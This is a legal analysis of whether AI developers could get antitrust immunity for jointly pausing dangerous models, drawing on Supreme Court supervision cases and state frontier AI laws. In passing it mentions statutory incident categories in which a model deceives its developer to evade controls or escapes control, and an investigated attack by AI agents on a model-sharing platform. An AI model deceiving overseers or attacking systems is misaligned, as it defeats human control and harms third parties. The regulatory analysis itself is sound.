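Suppose a state passes a law allowing developers to test one another's models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. The developers find that one model can help build a biological weapon, and they all agree not to release any model with that capability.

The developers could argue that the legislature must have expected them to act on what they found, since tests without consequences would be pointless. That argument resembles the one that failed in *Phoebe Putney*. Each developer can respond to the result alone, by adding safeguards or holding back its own model, so joint testing does not ordinarily lead to a joint pause. A court would probably treat the pause as a different restraint that the legislature did not authorise. Even if the statute also permitted "appropriate joint measures" after a test, that might not help, because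 those words also cover harmless steps such as publishing a warning.

The legislature could solve the problem by authorising developers to agree to delay a model's release after it fails a test. It could also forbid the release of any model that fails, and developers would then need no agreement and no antitrust immunity for one.

### Writing a law for technology that changes

AI developers may want to coordinate in ways that the legislature did not foresee. For example, a law passed a few years ago might cover training runs above a certain amount of computing power but not an agreement to limit how many AI agents a company uses to design its next model. Such a limit is one way to slow the self-improvement that worried Amodei.

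Under *Southern Motor Carriers*, a legislature could authorise agreements that slow the growth of dangerous capabilities and let an agency decide which capabilities count, what tests to use and where to set the thresholds. The agency could update these without a new statute. Such a law would cover a limit on AI agents because the limit's purpose and effect are to slow capability growth. If the statute mentioned only delays in "training or releasing" a model, the developers would have to argue that limiting agents is a way of delaying training, and a court that reads *Phoebe Putney* strictly might reject that argument.

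A law can also be worded too broadly. One permitting "any agreement that promotes AI safety" might not show that the legislature meant to displace competition, because most such agreements do not restrict it. A court could conclude that the legislature had incident reports and shared research in mind and never considered a pause. It could also compare the law to Colorado's home-rule provision, which left cities to choose between competition and restraint. Letting an agency add new types of agreement would not fix the problem, because an agency cannot supply a policy that the legislature never adopted.

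The legislature therefore has to be specific about the restraint but not about the technology. In the Texas Water Code's statement of purpose, the Texas legislature called water utilities "by definition monopolies" and found that normal price competition does not serve the public interest in water supply. A legislature writing an AI statute could similarly find that competition to build more capable models faster endangers the public, and then permit limits on that competition. The finding would be strong evidence that the state had chosen to displace competition.

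## What must state officials do to supervise AI developers?

Even if a statute explicitly permits a pause, developers have no immunity unless state officials actively supervise it. Under *Midcal*, enforcing private terms is not enough to count as supervising them. Two later Supreme Court cases, one about a surgeon in Oregon and one about title insurance, settled much of what officials must do.

### The power to overturn a private decision

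Astoria, Oregon, had one hospital, and most of its staff doctors worked for a private practice called the Astoria Clinic. In 1973 the surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership in the clinic and set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors refused to deal with him professionally and sent surgery patients as far as 50 miles away. In 1981 a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practise there, and a clinic partner chaired the committee that heard the charges. Patrick resigned before the committee ruled. A jury found that clinic doctors had intended to injure competition and awarded $650,000, and the trial court tripled the award.

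The doctors claimed immunity because Oregon law required hospitals to have procedures for this kind of peer review. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that state officials must "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts" and disapprove those that conflict with state policy.

No state agency or court in Oregon could review the merits of a hospital's decision about a doctor and overturn it. The state's Health Division could make hospitals set up review procedures but could not reverse their decisions. Hospitals had to notify the state medical board when they ended a doctor's privileges, but the board could not restore them. Oregon's courts, if they heard such cases at all, would check only that the hospital had followed a reasonable procedure and had some evidence of danger to patients.

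A state AI office could fall short in the same ways. If developers only notify the office that they have paused, it has no more control than Oregon's medical board had. If the office can check that they followed their testing protocol but cannot lift the pause, its power is limited in the same way as the Health Division's.

The doctors also warned that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage honest peer review and so harm patients. The Court replied that the doctors should take this argument to Congress, which had passed a separate protection for peer review in 1986. AI developers who argue that supervision is too slow for a dangerous technology should expect the same reply.

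### Approval by silence

Title insurers protect buyers and lenders against defects in the public record of who owns a property. In several states they formed private rating bureaus, which set uniform fees for searching and examining those records. The states licensed the bureaus and authorised joint rates. A bureau filed its rates with the state insurance office under what lawyers call a negative option, meaning the rates took effect unless the office rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days.

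The insurance offices rarely used their powers. Wisconsin's commissioner asked for figures to justify a 1971 filing, approved the rates that year and did not receive the figures until 1978. In 1981 the Wisconsin office checked the data behind an 11 per cent increase but did not ask about the insurers' expenses, although one official testified that nobody could judge the rates properly without doing so. In Montana, officials let the bureau's only major filing take effect at once and told it to send further profit data, but the judge who heard the evidence found no sign that it ever did.

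A federal appeals court found the title insurers immune because each state had a programme with staff, funding and legal authority. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling for Wisconsin and Montana by six votes to three. It held that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. Officials must have "played a substantial role in determining the specifics of the economic policy". Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had supported the FTC because they did not want regulating an industry to create immunity automatically.

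The truckers' rates in *Southern Motor Carriers* could also take effect without further state action. The Court distinguished that case by pointing to the federal government's concession and to the commissions' regular hearings on rates.

Justice O'Connor objected in dissent that companies cannot control how hard officials work. Companies could do the same thing under identical laws in two states and learn afterwards that they were immune in only one. Given the threat of treble damages, O'Connor thought they would be "foolhardy" to take part in state programmes. Justice Scalia voted with the majority but agreed that some programmes would collapse for this reason. The title insurers had abandoned their bureaus between 1981 and 1985, after numerous private suits.

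O'Connor's objection has some force for AI developers, who could pause in good faith and lose their immunity because an official failed to review their agreement. But Wisconsin waited seven years for figures that the insurers' own bureau should have supplied. Developers can reduce the risk by answering every request for information and by waiting to carry out the agreement until the state has ruled on it.

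### What the Court always requires

The Court summarised the fixed requirements in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), in which a board made up mostly of dentists had tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision, and not only the procedure that led to it.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify particular decisions.
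- The state must actually make a decision.
- The supervisor must not be an active market participant, meaning someone who does business in the market concerned.

Beyond these requirements, the Court called the inquiry "flexible and context dependent". Officials need not take part in daily operations or manage every detail, but their review must give "realistic assurance" that private conduct promotes the state's policy and not merely the companies' interests. In *Ticor* the Court also declined to rule out supervision by sampling or through a specified rate of return, or a programme with an infrequent lapse. The Court does not ask whether the state's policy is efficient, so a state could approve a pause that most economists considered a mistake.

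The FTC's staff published more detailed guidance for licensing boards in October 2015. *Antitrust Law, Licensing Boards and North Carolina Dental*, by the law firm Robinson Bradshaw, summarises the guidance's examples, in which the supervisor gathers evidence, holds public hearings, compares the proposal with the legislature's standards and explains the decision in writing. In *"Active Supervision" After NC Dental* (2016), FTC lawyer Lisa Kopchik wrote that review should come before a restriction takes effect and that a negative option, under which a restriction takes effect unless the state objects, is not enough. The guidance does not bind courts, and the Supreme Court has not adopted all of it, but it indicates what the FTC would look for. Developers who followed it would have a better record to show a judge.

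### Supervising a pause step by step

Suppose a state has enacted the delay clause described earlier, and several developers agree to pause when any of their models scores too high on a test for dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table below is an inference from the cases.

| Step | What happens | Do the cases require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Developers submit the whole agreement, including tests, thresholds, penalties and restart conditions. | In effect, yes, because officials cannot judge terms they have not seen. |
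| Evidence | The office collects test results, the reasons for each threshold and the likely cost to customers. | Officials need enough evidence to judge the terms. Public hearings are a prudent addition. |
| Expert review | Specialists advise the office on the tests. | This is prudent. The deciding official must be independent of the market but need not be a specialist. |
| Decision | The office approves, rejects or changes the agreement and gives written reasons. | A decision is essential. Putting it in writing is prudent. |
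| Trigger | The office reviews each failed test and decides whether the other developers must pause. | Yes, unless the state has approved a formula that leaves almost nothing to judge. |
| Restart | The office decides when work may resume. | The state must be able to end the pause. Approving every restart is prudent. |
| Renewal | The approval expires unless the office renews it. | Some re-examination is probably necessary. A fixed expiry date is prudent. |
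| Trade secrets | The office keeps sensitive evidence confidential and publishes a redacted decision. | No, but secrecy cannot excuse developers from showing officials the evidence. |

Officials have to review whether the evidence justifies the pause. An office might confirm that a model scored 70 per cent on a test without asking whether that score indicates a real danger. Wisconsin made the same mistake when it checked the insurers' figures for accuracy but ignored their expenses. Officials should also ask whether a narrower restraint would be enough, such as delaying a model's release but letting research continue. The Supreme Court has not required them to ask this, but doing so would help an office show that it had exercised its own judgement.

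The trigger for a pause is the hardest step to supervise. Approving the tests in advance resembles approving a hospital's peer-review procedures, which was not enough for immunity in *Patrick*. If an evaluator has to judge whether a model would give real help to someone building a weapon, officials must be able to reverse that judgement. A numerical trigger leaves less to decide. If the state itself has determined that all participants pause for 30 days after any score above 60 per cent, developers could compare the rule to the fixed rates of return that the Court left open as a possible means of supervision in *Ticor*. Officials would still have to check that the score was genuine.

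Some dangers may require developers to stop within hours. Each developer can stop immediately on its own, but developers that stop under an agreement are exposed to antitrust liability until the office acts. To avoid this, the legislature could authorize the office to order a short emergency pause. Under *Fisher*, the developers would not need immunity for that period.

Resuming work after a pause restores competition, so a restart does not itself need antitrust immunity. But if the agreement requires rivals' consent to a restart, they could prolong the pause for commercial reasons. The state can remove that power by ending each pause on a set date unless the office extends it. This would reverse the negative option, because competition would resume if officials did nothing.

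No case sets a period for renewing approval. In *Midcal*, however, the Court faulted California for never re-examining its wine programme, and in *Ticor* it explained immunity as respect for "ongoing regulation by the State". A threshold that made sense for one generation of models may also be too strict or too lax for the next. Approval for six months at a time would make officials review the agreement before the evidence became badly out of date.

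California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, offers one model for protecting trade secrets. It exempts safety incident reports from public-records requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, and it bars the state from publishing trade secrets in its annual report on those incidents. An office supervising a pause would hold more sensitive material, including test results for unreleased models. It would have to protect this material from hackers and from the other developers, who could use a rival's launch plans to coordinate in ways the state had not approved.

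### Staff, money and time

Developers send the reports required by SB 53 to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. According to a legislative analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

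The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for this work at Cal OES, which has 1,914 positions. The legislative analysis had estimated that the work might cost the agency low millions of dollars a year. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53 and reports yearly on whistleblowers' disclosures. The law does not require either agency to run its own tests on frontier models.

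Cal OES collects the reports through a portal at its cybersecurity centre. The centre's page on SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, describes how to submit reports and mentions no power to approve or reject what developers do. The centre's staff may understand computer security well, but judging whether a model can help design a pathogen also takes knowledge of biology and AI testing.

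New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the office can make rules and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Government Technology, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience than Cal OES in examining companies, but not in examining AI models.

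No state has yet had to approve an AI safety agreement, so other fields are the only guide to how long a decision might take. The title-insurance offices had about 30 days to reject a filing. The National Law Review describes an arrangement that gives an official fifteen days just to decide whether to review a licensing board's decision. AI developers can release a new model in about that time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

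Officials could take several months to review the original agreement, since nobody would have stopped work yet. They would have to rule much faster when a failed test triggers the agreement, because the dangerous model might otherwise reach the public first. A state would therefore need to settle the general terms in advance and give officials a few days to rule on each failed test.

The number of decisions could be manageable. If four developers each submitted four models a year, the office would receive a new set of results about every three weeks, and only the failures would require a ruling on a pause. Two people might keep up with the filings, but if they could not understand the evidence, they would probably approve whatever the developers proposed, much as Wisconsin's officials did. The legislature could make participating developers pay for more staff and let the office choose whom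 to hire.

### Relying on outside tests

A small office would probably need others to test the models. No case forbids this, as long as officials exercise "independent judgment and control," as the Court put it in *Ticor*. The trucking commissions, for example, used the industry's own submissions as the starting point for their hearings.

In *Hoover*, the Arizona bar examination case, the Arizona Supreme Court specified the subjects, approved the grading formula and made the final decisions, but left the grading to its committee, as Kopchik notes. An AI office could similarly choose the dangers to test for, approve the scoring and make the final ruling, while an outside evaluator ran the tests. The comparison is imperfect because the court was acting as the state itself, whereas an AI office would have to prove that it had actively supervised private companies.

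The office would surrender its judgement if the statute made the evaluator's findings binding. Limited authority can also be a problem, even when officials review carefully. In *Ticor*, a Connecticut official testified that he had carefully reviewed a 20 per cent rate increase but lacked authority to question some expenses he considered high. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Connecticut's supervision was adequate and sent that part of the case back. An AI office would be safer with the power to see an evaluator's raw results, order a second test and reject the conclusion. It could also repeat a sample of the tests, since the Court left room for sampling.

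Test results from a federal agency are less likely to be commercially biased, because the agency does not sell models. But a finding that a model is dangerous does not determine whether every rival should stop work, or for how long. State officials would have to decide both questions, and their answers would determine how much the pause restrains competition.

California and New York already allow some reliance on federal rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Cal OES may accept federal incident-reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's, and New York's office may approve federal alternatives for incident reporting. A state could similarly adopt a federal capability test after examining it. But if the statute tied the pause to whatever threshold a federal agency set, the agency could lengthen the pause without any decision by the state.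 The state office could avoid this by adopting a specific version of the test and reviewing each update before it took effect.

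## Can a board that includes AI companies oversee the industry?

A state that lacks AI expertise could appoint people from the companies that build frontier models to its oversight board. But if those people control the board's decisions, it may not have antitrust immunity unless the state actively supervises it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state board needs this supervision for immunity if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active participants in the market it regulates.

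### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina law made the dental board a state agency. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and the state's other dentists chose them in elections the board ran. Dental hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth, a consumer. The law gave public officials no way to remove an elected member.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the period in dispute earned substantial fees from the service. By 2003 other businesses were offering it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board chose a dentist to lead an investigation, and the board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle" with the newcomers.

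State law did not specify whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have written a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have had to approve, or asked a court to stop non-dentists from offering the service. Instead, starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters on official letterhead, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against whitening, and suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. The non-dentists stopped offering the service.

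The FTC charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. The agency rejected the board's claim to immunity because the state had not supervised the campaign. It also rejected the board's safety defence, citing "a wealth of evidence" that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. The FTC ordered the board to stop telling non-dentists that they could not offer the service, and a federal appeals court upheld the order.

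### Why six justices treated a state agency like a trade association

The Supreme Court affirmed, six to three. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the need for supervision depends on the risk of self-dealing, not on whether a state calls a body an agency. Without accusing the dentists of bad faith, the majority reasoned that people who regulate their own market can confuse their ethical standards with their business interests without noticing. It thought a board run by practising dentists was more like a trade association with government powers than like the cities that *Hallie* had excused from supervision.

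An AI board could face the same difficulty even if all its members were sincere. For example, a board controlled by employees of leading developers might ban powerful models that anyone can download and run. The members may believe that such models are too dangerous, but their employers also sell access to competing models. Under the dental ruling, the board would need state supervision, and a court would not have to decide which motive was stronger.

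Justice Alito argued in dissent that the dental board was plainly part of the state. The legislature had created it, defined its duties and let it sue in the state's name. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Alito found it puzzling that a state agency now needed supervision when a city, which is not sovereign, did not. California's raisin programme had also depended on growers' participation, and the Court in *Parker* had not asked whether the growers had captured it. The comparison is imperfect, because a commission appointed mainly by the governor could rewrite the growers' plan, while the dentists avoided the commission that could have reviewed their policy.

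Legal scholars disagree about what was wrong with the board. Nachbar thinks the majority should have objected to its lack of democratic legitimacy. If North Carolina had put its lawyers in charge of dentistry, they would have had no financial stake in the rules, but the public would still have had no say. Volokh considers the majority's test of financial disinterest sensible for the limited purposes of antitrust law, but concedes that it is an odd way to define a state. If a governor took a share of an industry's profits, most people would still regard the governor's decisions as the state's.

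These theories could lead to different boards for AI. If AI safety charities elected the members, the board might have no commercial interest in the market, but it would be open to Nachbar's objection. If the governor appointed employees of AI companies, the board would have a link to voters but could still fail the Court's test.

### What counts as control and as active participation

The majority did not define a "controlling number" or explain how much business makes a participant "active". Alito asked whether a minority that could block decisions, or a chair who set the agenda, would count as controlling. He also asked whether members who stop practising while they serve, or dentists who do not whiten teeth, would count as active participants.

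FTC staff answered some of these questions in their October 2015 guidance. According to Mintz's *FTC Answers the Call for Guidance Regarding Antitrust Compliance* (2015), a law firm's summary, staff believe market participants can control a board's decision without holding a majority, either through a legal veto or because other members follow them by tradition or in practice. Staff treat a member as an active participant if the board licenses that person or has authority over any service the person provides. This applies even if the particular restriction does not affect the member, and whether the governor or the profession chose them. A professional who temporarily stops working to serve on the board still counts as an active participant.

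A hypothetical seven-member AI board might include two members from frontier developers. If restricting a model's release takes a simple majority, those two cannot decide the matter alone, but if it takes six votes, they can block any restriction and bargain over the terms of those they allow. FTC staff would probably regard that veto as a sign of control. Even without a veto, the two might control the board if they were the only members who had ever trained a frontier model and the others usually deferred to them.

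In the staff's view, states could avoid the conflict with antitrust law by limiting a board to an advisory role or appointing only people with no financial interest in the occupation it regulates. Adding one public official to an industry-controlled board, even as a full voting member, would not be enough unless that official could reject the board's decisions. Regular advice from the state attorney general would not be enough either.

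A state could also ask a board to supervise a pause that developers had written. The limits on industry members are stricter in this role, because a supervisor cannot be an active market participant. If developers' employees controlled the board, another state official would have to review the pause. The Court has not decided whether a single industry member without a veto would disqualify a supervising board, so a state would be safer appointing none.

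### Teladoc, SmileDirectClub and the Louisiana appraisers

After the dental ruling, companies began to challenge other boards. Teladoc, which offers medical consultations by phone and video, sued the Texas Medical Board over a 2010 rule that required a physical examination before a doctor could prescribe drugs. Practising doctors dominated the board, so both sides agreed that it needed active supervision. Texas argued that its courts provided that supervision, because anyone could ask a judge to strike down an unlawful or arbitrary rule.

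A federal district judge rejected that argument in 2015, and the board appealed but later withdrew. Volokh, who had written a brief in the case for himself and 54 other scholars, thinks the judge was right. Courts usually defer to agencies, asking only whether a decision is within the agency's authority and has adequate reasons. Many different choices could pass that test, so a court can uphold one without deciding whether it agrees with it. Volokh would accept judicial review as active supervision only if a court heard the case and upheld the restriction on its merits. An AI board controlled by developers therefore could not rely on a competitor's right to sue as its active supervision.

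Some states gave officials more power to review boards' decisions. Under a 2016 Georgia law, the governor reviews the rules of professional boards. The state's dental board then adopted a rule requiring a licensed dentist to be in the building when staff scan customers' teeth for aligners. SmileDirectClub, which sold aligners and used technicians to take the scans, sued the board's members, who argued that the governor had supervised them by approving the rule.

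In 2019 a federal district court refused to dismiss *SmileDirectClub v. Battle*. The full Eleventh Circuit dismissed the board members' appeal as premature in 2021, without deciding whether the governor's approval was adequate supervision. A governor's signature on an AI board's rule might therefore not end a lawsuit early. The state would have a stronger defence if it could show what evidence the governor's staff had examined.

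Louisiana's appraisers' board regulated the fees that appraisal management companies, which arrange property valuations for lenders, paid to appraisers. In 2017 the FTC alleged that the board was restraining price competition. The governor responded with an executive order requiring state officials to review the board's work on fees. The FTC still rejected the board's immunity defence in April 2018 and, as Volokh notes, demanded meaningful review of the merits. The board settled the case in 2021.

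The fifteen-day arrangement that the National Law Review describes gives the state more formal power. If the official chooses to review a board's decision, the decision becomes only a proposal, which the state's commissioner can change or reject. This is the power the state needs, but under *Ticor* it counts only if officials use it.

### How the ruling applies to proposed AI bodies

California legislators have considered several ways to involve the industry in AI oversight. The fourth column below is an inference from the dental case and the earlier supervision cases.

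| Body | Who chooses it | Industry's role | Would it need active supervision to restrict competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Frontier Models, in SB 1047 (2024) | The governor and legislative leaders | One of nine seats, with a ban on financial interests in regulated companies | Probably not |
| Private regulatory organisations, in SB 813 (2025) | The attorney general | None required, but each organisation is private | Yes |
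| Standards commission, in SB 813 (June 2026) | Mostly the governor | Two of seven seats | Probably not, unless those two controlled decisions |
| Verification organisations, in SB 813 as enacted | The state's Government Operations Agency | Rival companies' engineers advise the agency, and audited companies may pay the auditors | Yes, but the law gives them no power to restrict models |

SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a board to approve state regulations, including updates to the definition of the models the bill covered. One seat was for the AI industry, but a ban on financial interests would have excluded employees and shareholders of the developers under the board's authority. The governor could have filled the seat with someone from a company whose models were too small for the bill to cover. This is close to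 the disinterested board that FTC staff recommended.

The first version of SB 813 would have relied much more on private bodies. The attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) criticised the plan's safeguards. The bill required the attorney general to assess each organisation's independence from the AI industry but set no minimum standard, and the organisations would have audited their own independence. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become one of these organisations.

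The attorney general could have refused or revoked a designation but not changed an organisation's plan. If an organisation had refused to certify any downloadable model, developers of such models would have lost a valuable legal defence while their rivals kept it. Immunity requires officials who can veto or change a particular restriction, so the power to revoke the organisation's designation later probably would not have been enough. An amended version of the bill directed the attorney general to set minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules, and allowed fees on applicants and designated organisations to cover the state's costs, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

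By June 2026 legislators had turned to a seven-member public commission that would set standards for AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists one seat for a business with more than 100 workers and one for a smaller business. Either business could develop AI or only deploy it, so a retailer with a customer-service chatbot might have qualified. The other five members would have been an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board or their delegates. The two business members would have needed two more votes for a majority.

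Legislators dropped the commission before the bill passed, and Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. An audit can serve as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not settle the case. Since the organisations cannot keep a model off the market, their ordinary work should not raise the problem in the dental case.

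The enacted law requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The groups advise on standards and the agency decides, an arrangement that resembles the advisory role FTC staff consider safe. The engineers should also have Noerr-Pennington immunity when they recommend a standard to the agency. But if they agreed among themselves to withhold models that failed a proposed test, SB 813 would not protect them, because it does not authorise that agreement and the agency would not have approved it.

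Newsom also signed AB 1405, a companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. If established auditors ever gained control over who could register, they could exclude new auditors, much as the dentists excluded teeth whiteners.

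Other states are considering similar systems. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot in which the consumer protection department would approve up to five verification organisations, Fathom reported. Virginia ordered a study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). Ohio's HB 628, as introduced, would license verification organisations and create an advisory council in the attorney general's office. The council would exercise duties granted by the attorney general, according to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026). If those duties included binding decisions and AI companies controlled the council, it would need supervision even though it is called advisory.

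### Shareholders, paid auditors and employees on leave

Some potential board members do not sell AI models but have financial ties to companies that do. No court has decided how the dental ruling applies to them.

A computer science professor who owns shares in a frontier developer but provides no service that the board regulates falls outside the FTC staff's definition of an active participant. But the shares could gain value if the board restricted a rival, so the board would include someone with a financial interest in its decisions. A plaintiff could argue that the Court cared more about private incentives than job titles. The defence would answer that owning shares is not active participation in a market. The state could avoid the dispute by requiring the professor to sell the shares before joining, as SB 1047 would have done.

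Auditors who depend on fees from AI developers could lose future work if their findings are harsh, even if no client asks for a favourable result. SB 813 lets verification organisations accept payment at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the outcome. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their independence. These rules remove the most direct conflicts, but auditors still have a reason to keep their clients happy.

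Independence can also be hard to finance. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use, and OpenAI paid for them. The payment shows how costly an investigation can be without a developer's help, though it does not show that METR's findings were biased.

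For antitrust purposes, an auditor's role matters more than who pays the auditor. An auditor who only reports test results to a disinterested official does not decide whether to restrict competition, but one who can trigger a pause without the official's approval does. Because the auditor is a private party, that pause would lack state supervision even if the state paid the fees. An auditor who sits on a board that also regulates auditors is an active market participant under the FTC staff's definition.

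The clearest case is an engineer who takes two years' leave from an AI company to serve on a board. FTC staff would probably still count the engineer as an active participant, because the engineer expects to return and could benefit from decisions that help the company. Resigning permanently would remove most of that problem, but an engineer who kept company shares would be in the same position as the professor.

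### Expertise and self-interest

Alito warned that disinterested regulators might not understand the profession they regulate. Accountants on a dental board would have less reason to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. AI expertise is probably scarcer than dental expertise. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column republished in CPA Practice Advisor, argues that the profession meant to carry them out does not yet exist. Fathom told California legislators that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become private regulators under the first version of SB 813.

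The majority answered that a state may keep practitioners on its boards if someone else actively supervises them. This only partly solves the problem, because the supervisor must understand a board's decision well enough to judge it. FTC staff do not accept a cursory review followed by routine approval. A state that appoints AI engineers because its officials lack expertise would therefore still have to find a disinterested expert to review their work.

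The board in the dental case had also warned that the threat of damages would discourage people from serving. The Court did not decide whether board members can be personally liable for damages, since the FTC had not asked for any, but it noted that states can pay for members' legal defence and cover their losses. Doing so for an AI board could be expensive for a state. If the board delayed a product with millions of subscribers, even a small loss to each could add up to a large claim, which a court would triple.

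Alito also pointed out that an industry can capture regulators who do not work in it. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company might favour that company even if they own no shares in it. Alito concluded that courts should stop asking whether private interests control a state agency. But a test that misses some conflicts can still catch the most obvious ones, and courts can check who employs a board member much more easily than they can measure the influence of a possible future job.

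A state can get much of the industry's knowledge without giving companies a vote on the board. Developers' engineers could explain test results and criticise draft standards, while academics and former engineers who own no shares in the companies make the decisions. But the former engineers' knowledge would soon be out of date, because companies release new models every few months, so the board would need the power to question current employees and inspect unreleased models.

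## Do any existing state AI laws meet the tests?

None of the leading state AI laws would give developers immunity for a joint pause. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers directly, while Colorado, Texas and Utah have broader AI laws. Most of these laws place duties on each company separately, so they do not authorise rivals to restrain competition or assign anyone to supervise such a restraint. Texas and Utah come closer in one respect, because officials there approve individual projects, but this relaxes state rules rather than limiting competition. No court has applied the state-action doctrine to any of these laws, so these conclusions are inferences from the statutes and from cases about other industries.

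### One template in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as largely modelled on the other two. SB 53 is already in force. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

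All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

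A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to deploy a model. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. But the company chooses its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

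California and New York each have one office that receives reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois requires developers to report them to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber passed. Annual independent audits in Illinois start in 2028 and check whether large developers have complied with the law and their own frameworks.

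### What officials can do with the reports

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review critical safety incident reports", according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These reports cover incidents inside one company, not agreements between companies. Cal OES can pass them to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to approve a model, delay one or end a delay. Developers would therefore struggle to argue that this is the review *Patrick* requires.

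California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. These penalties enforce companies' own promises, but under *Midcal*, enforcing private terms does not count as supervising them.

The offices might not even learn promptly of an event that would trigger a pause. The laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

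- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

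A model that scores too high on a biological weapons test does not fit any of these descriptions. The state might learn of the result from the summaries that large developers submit about models they use internally, but these normally arrive only every three months, and the developers would have to decide whether to pause before the next one arrived.

### What the laws say about competition

The main provisions of the three frontier laws do not use the word "antitrust," and none of them mentions agreements between competitors. California's legislature did mention competition in its findings, but as something to encourage: "Greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust." New York's legislature adopted the same sentence in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

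A court would probably not read that sentence as forbidding a pause, since it is about the benefits of disclosure. But developers seeking immunity have to show that the state chose to displace competition, and this finding suggests it did not. California's legislators also knew how to invoke the state-action doctrine, because in the same year they passed AB 1340, which expressly invokes it for collective bargaining by ride-hail drivers.

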